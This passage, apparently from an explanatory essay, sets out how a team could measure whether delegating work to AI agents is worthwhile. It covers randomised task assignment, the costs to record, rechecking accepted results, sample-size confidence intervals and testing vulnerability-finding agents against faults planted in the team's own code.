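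A team could find out by taking tasks it would normally do by hand and giving a random half of them to an agent. For every task, it would need to record:

- the type of task and how long a person expected it to take
- the time spent on briefing, checking and correcting the agent, or on doing the task by hand
- the agent's fees
- whether the result was good enough to use
- any errors that somebody found later, and what they cost

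The later errors matter because a careless checker will seem very efficient at first. A second person should therefore recheck a random sample of the accepted results from both groups.

The team would also need to test the agent on enough tasks. Suppose briefing and checking take an hour on a three-hour task, so that delegation breaks even at a success rate of 33%. If the agent's measured success rate is 46% on 20 tasks, its true rate could plausibly be from about 24% to 68%, so delegation may or may not be worthwhile. With the same measured rate on 100 tasks, the range narrows to 36% to 56%, which is entirely above the break-even rate, and delegation looks worthwhile.

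A team that uses agents to look for vulnerabilities also has to measure what the agents miss. It could put known faults back into a copy of its own code, much as DARPA planted faults, and count how many the agent and the team's testers each find in the same number of working hours. It should also record why people accepted or rejected each report. *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (Wienczkowski, 2026) reviewed 55 studies and found no system that used these decisions to improve its later tests.

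Any such record goes out of date quickly. In the example with a 33% break-even point, a team with OpenAI's success rates would have been right to do the average task by hand in March, when agents completed 23% of tasks, but should have used an agent in October, when they completed 46%. A tester who tried an agent in the spring and gave up may have been right at the time but be underusing agents by the autumn.
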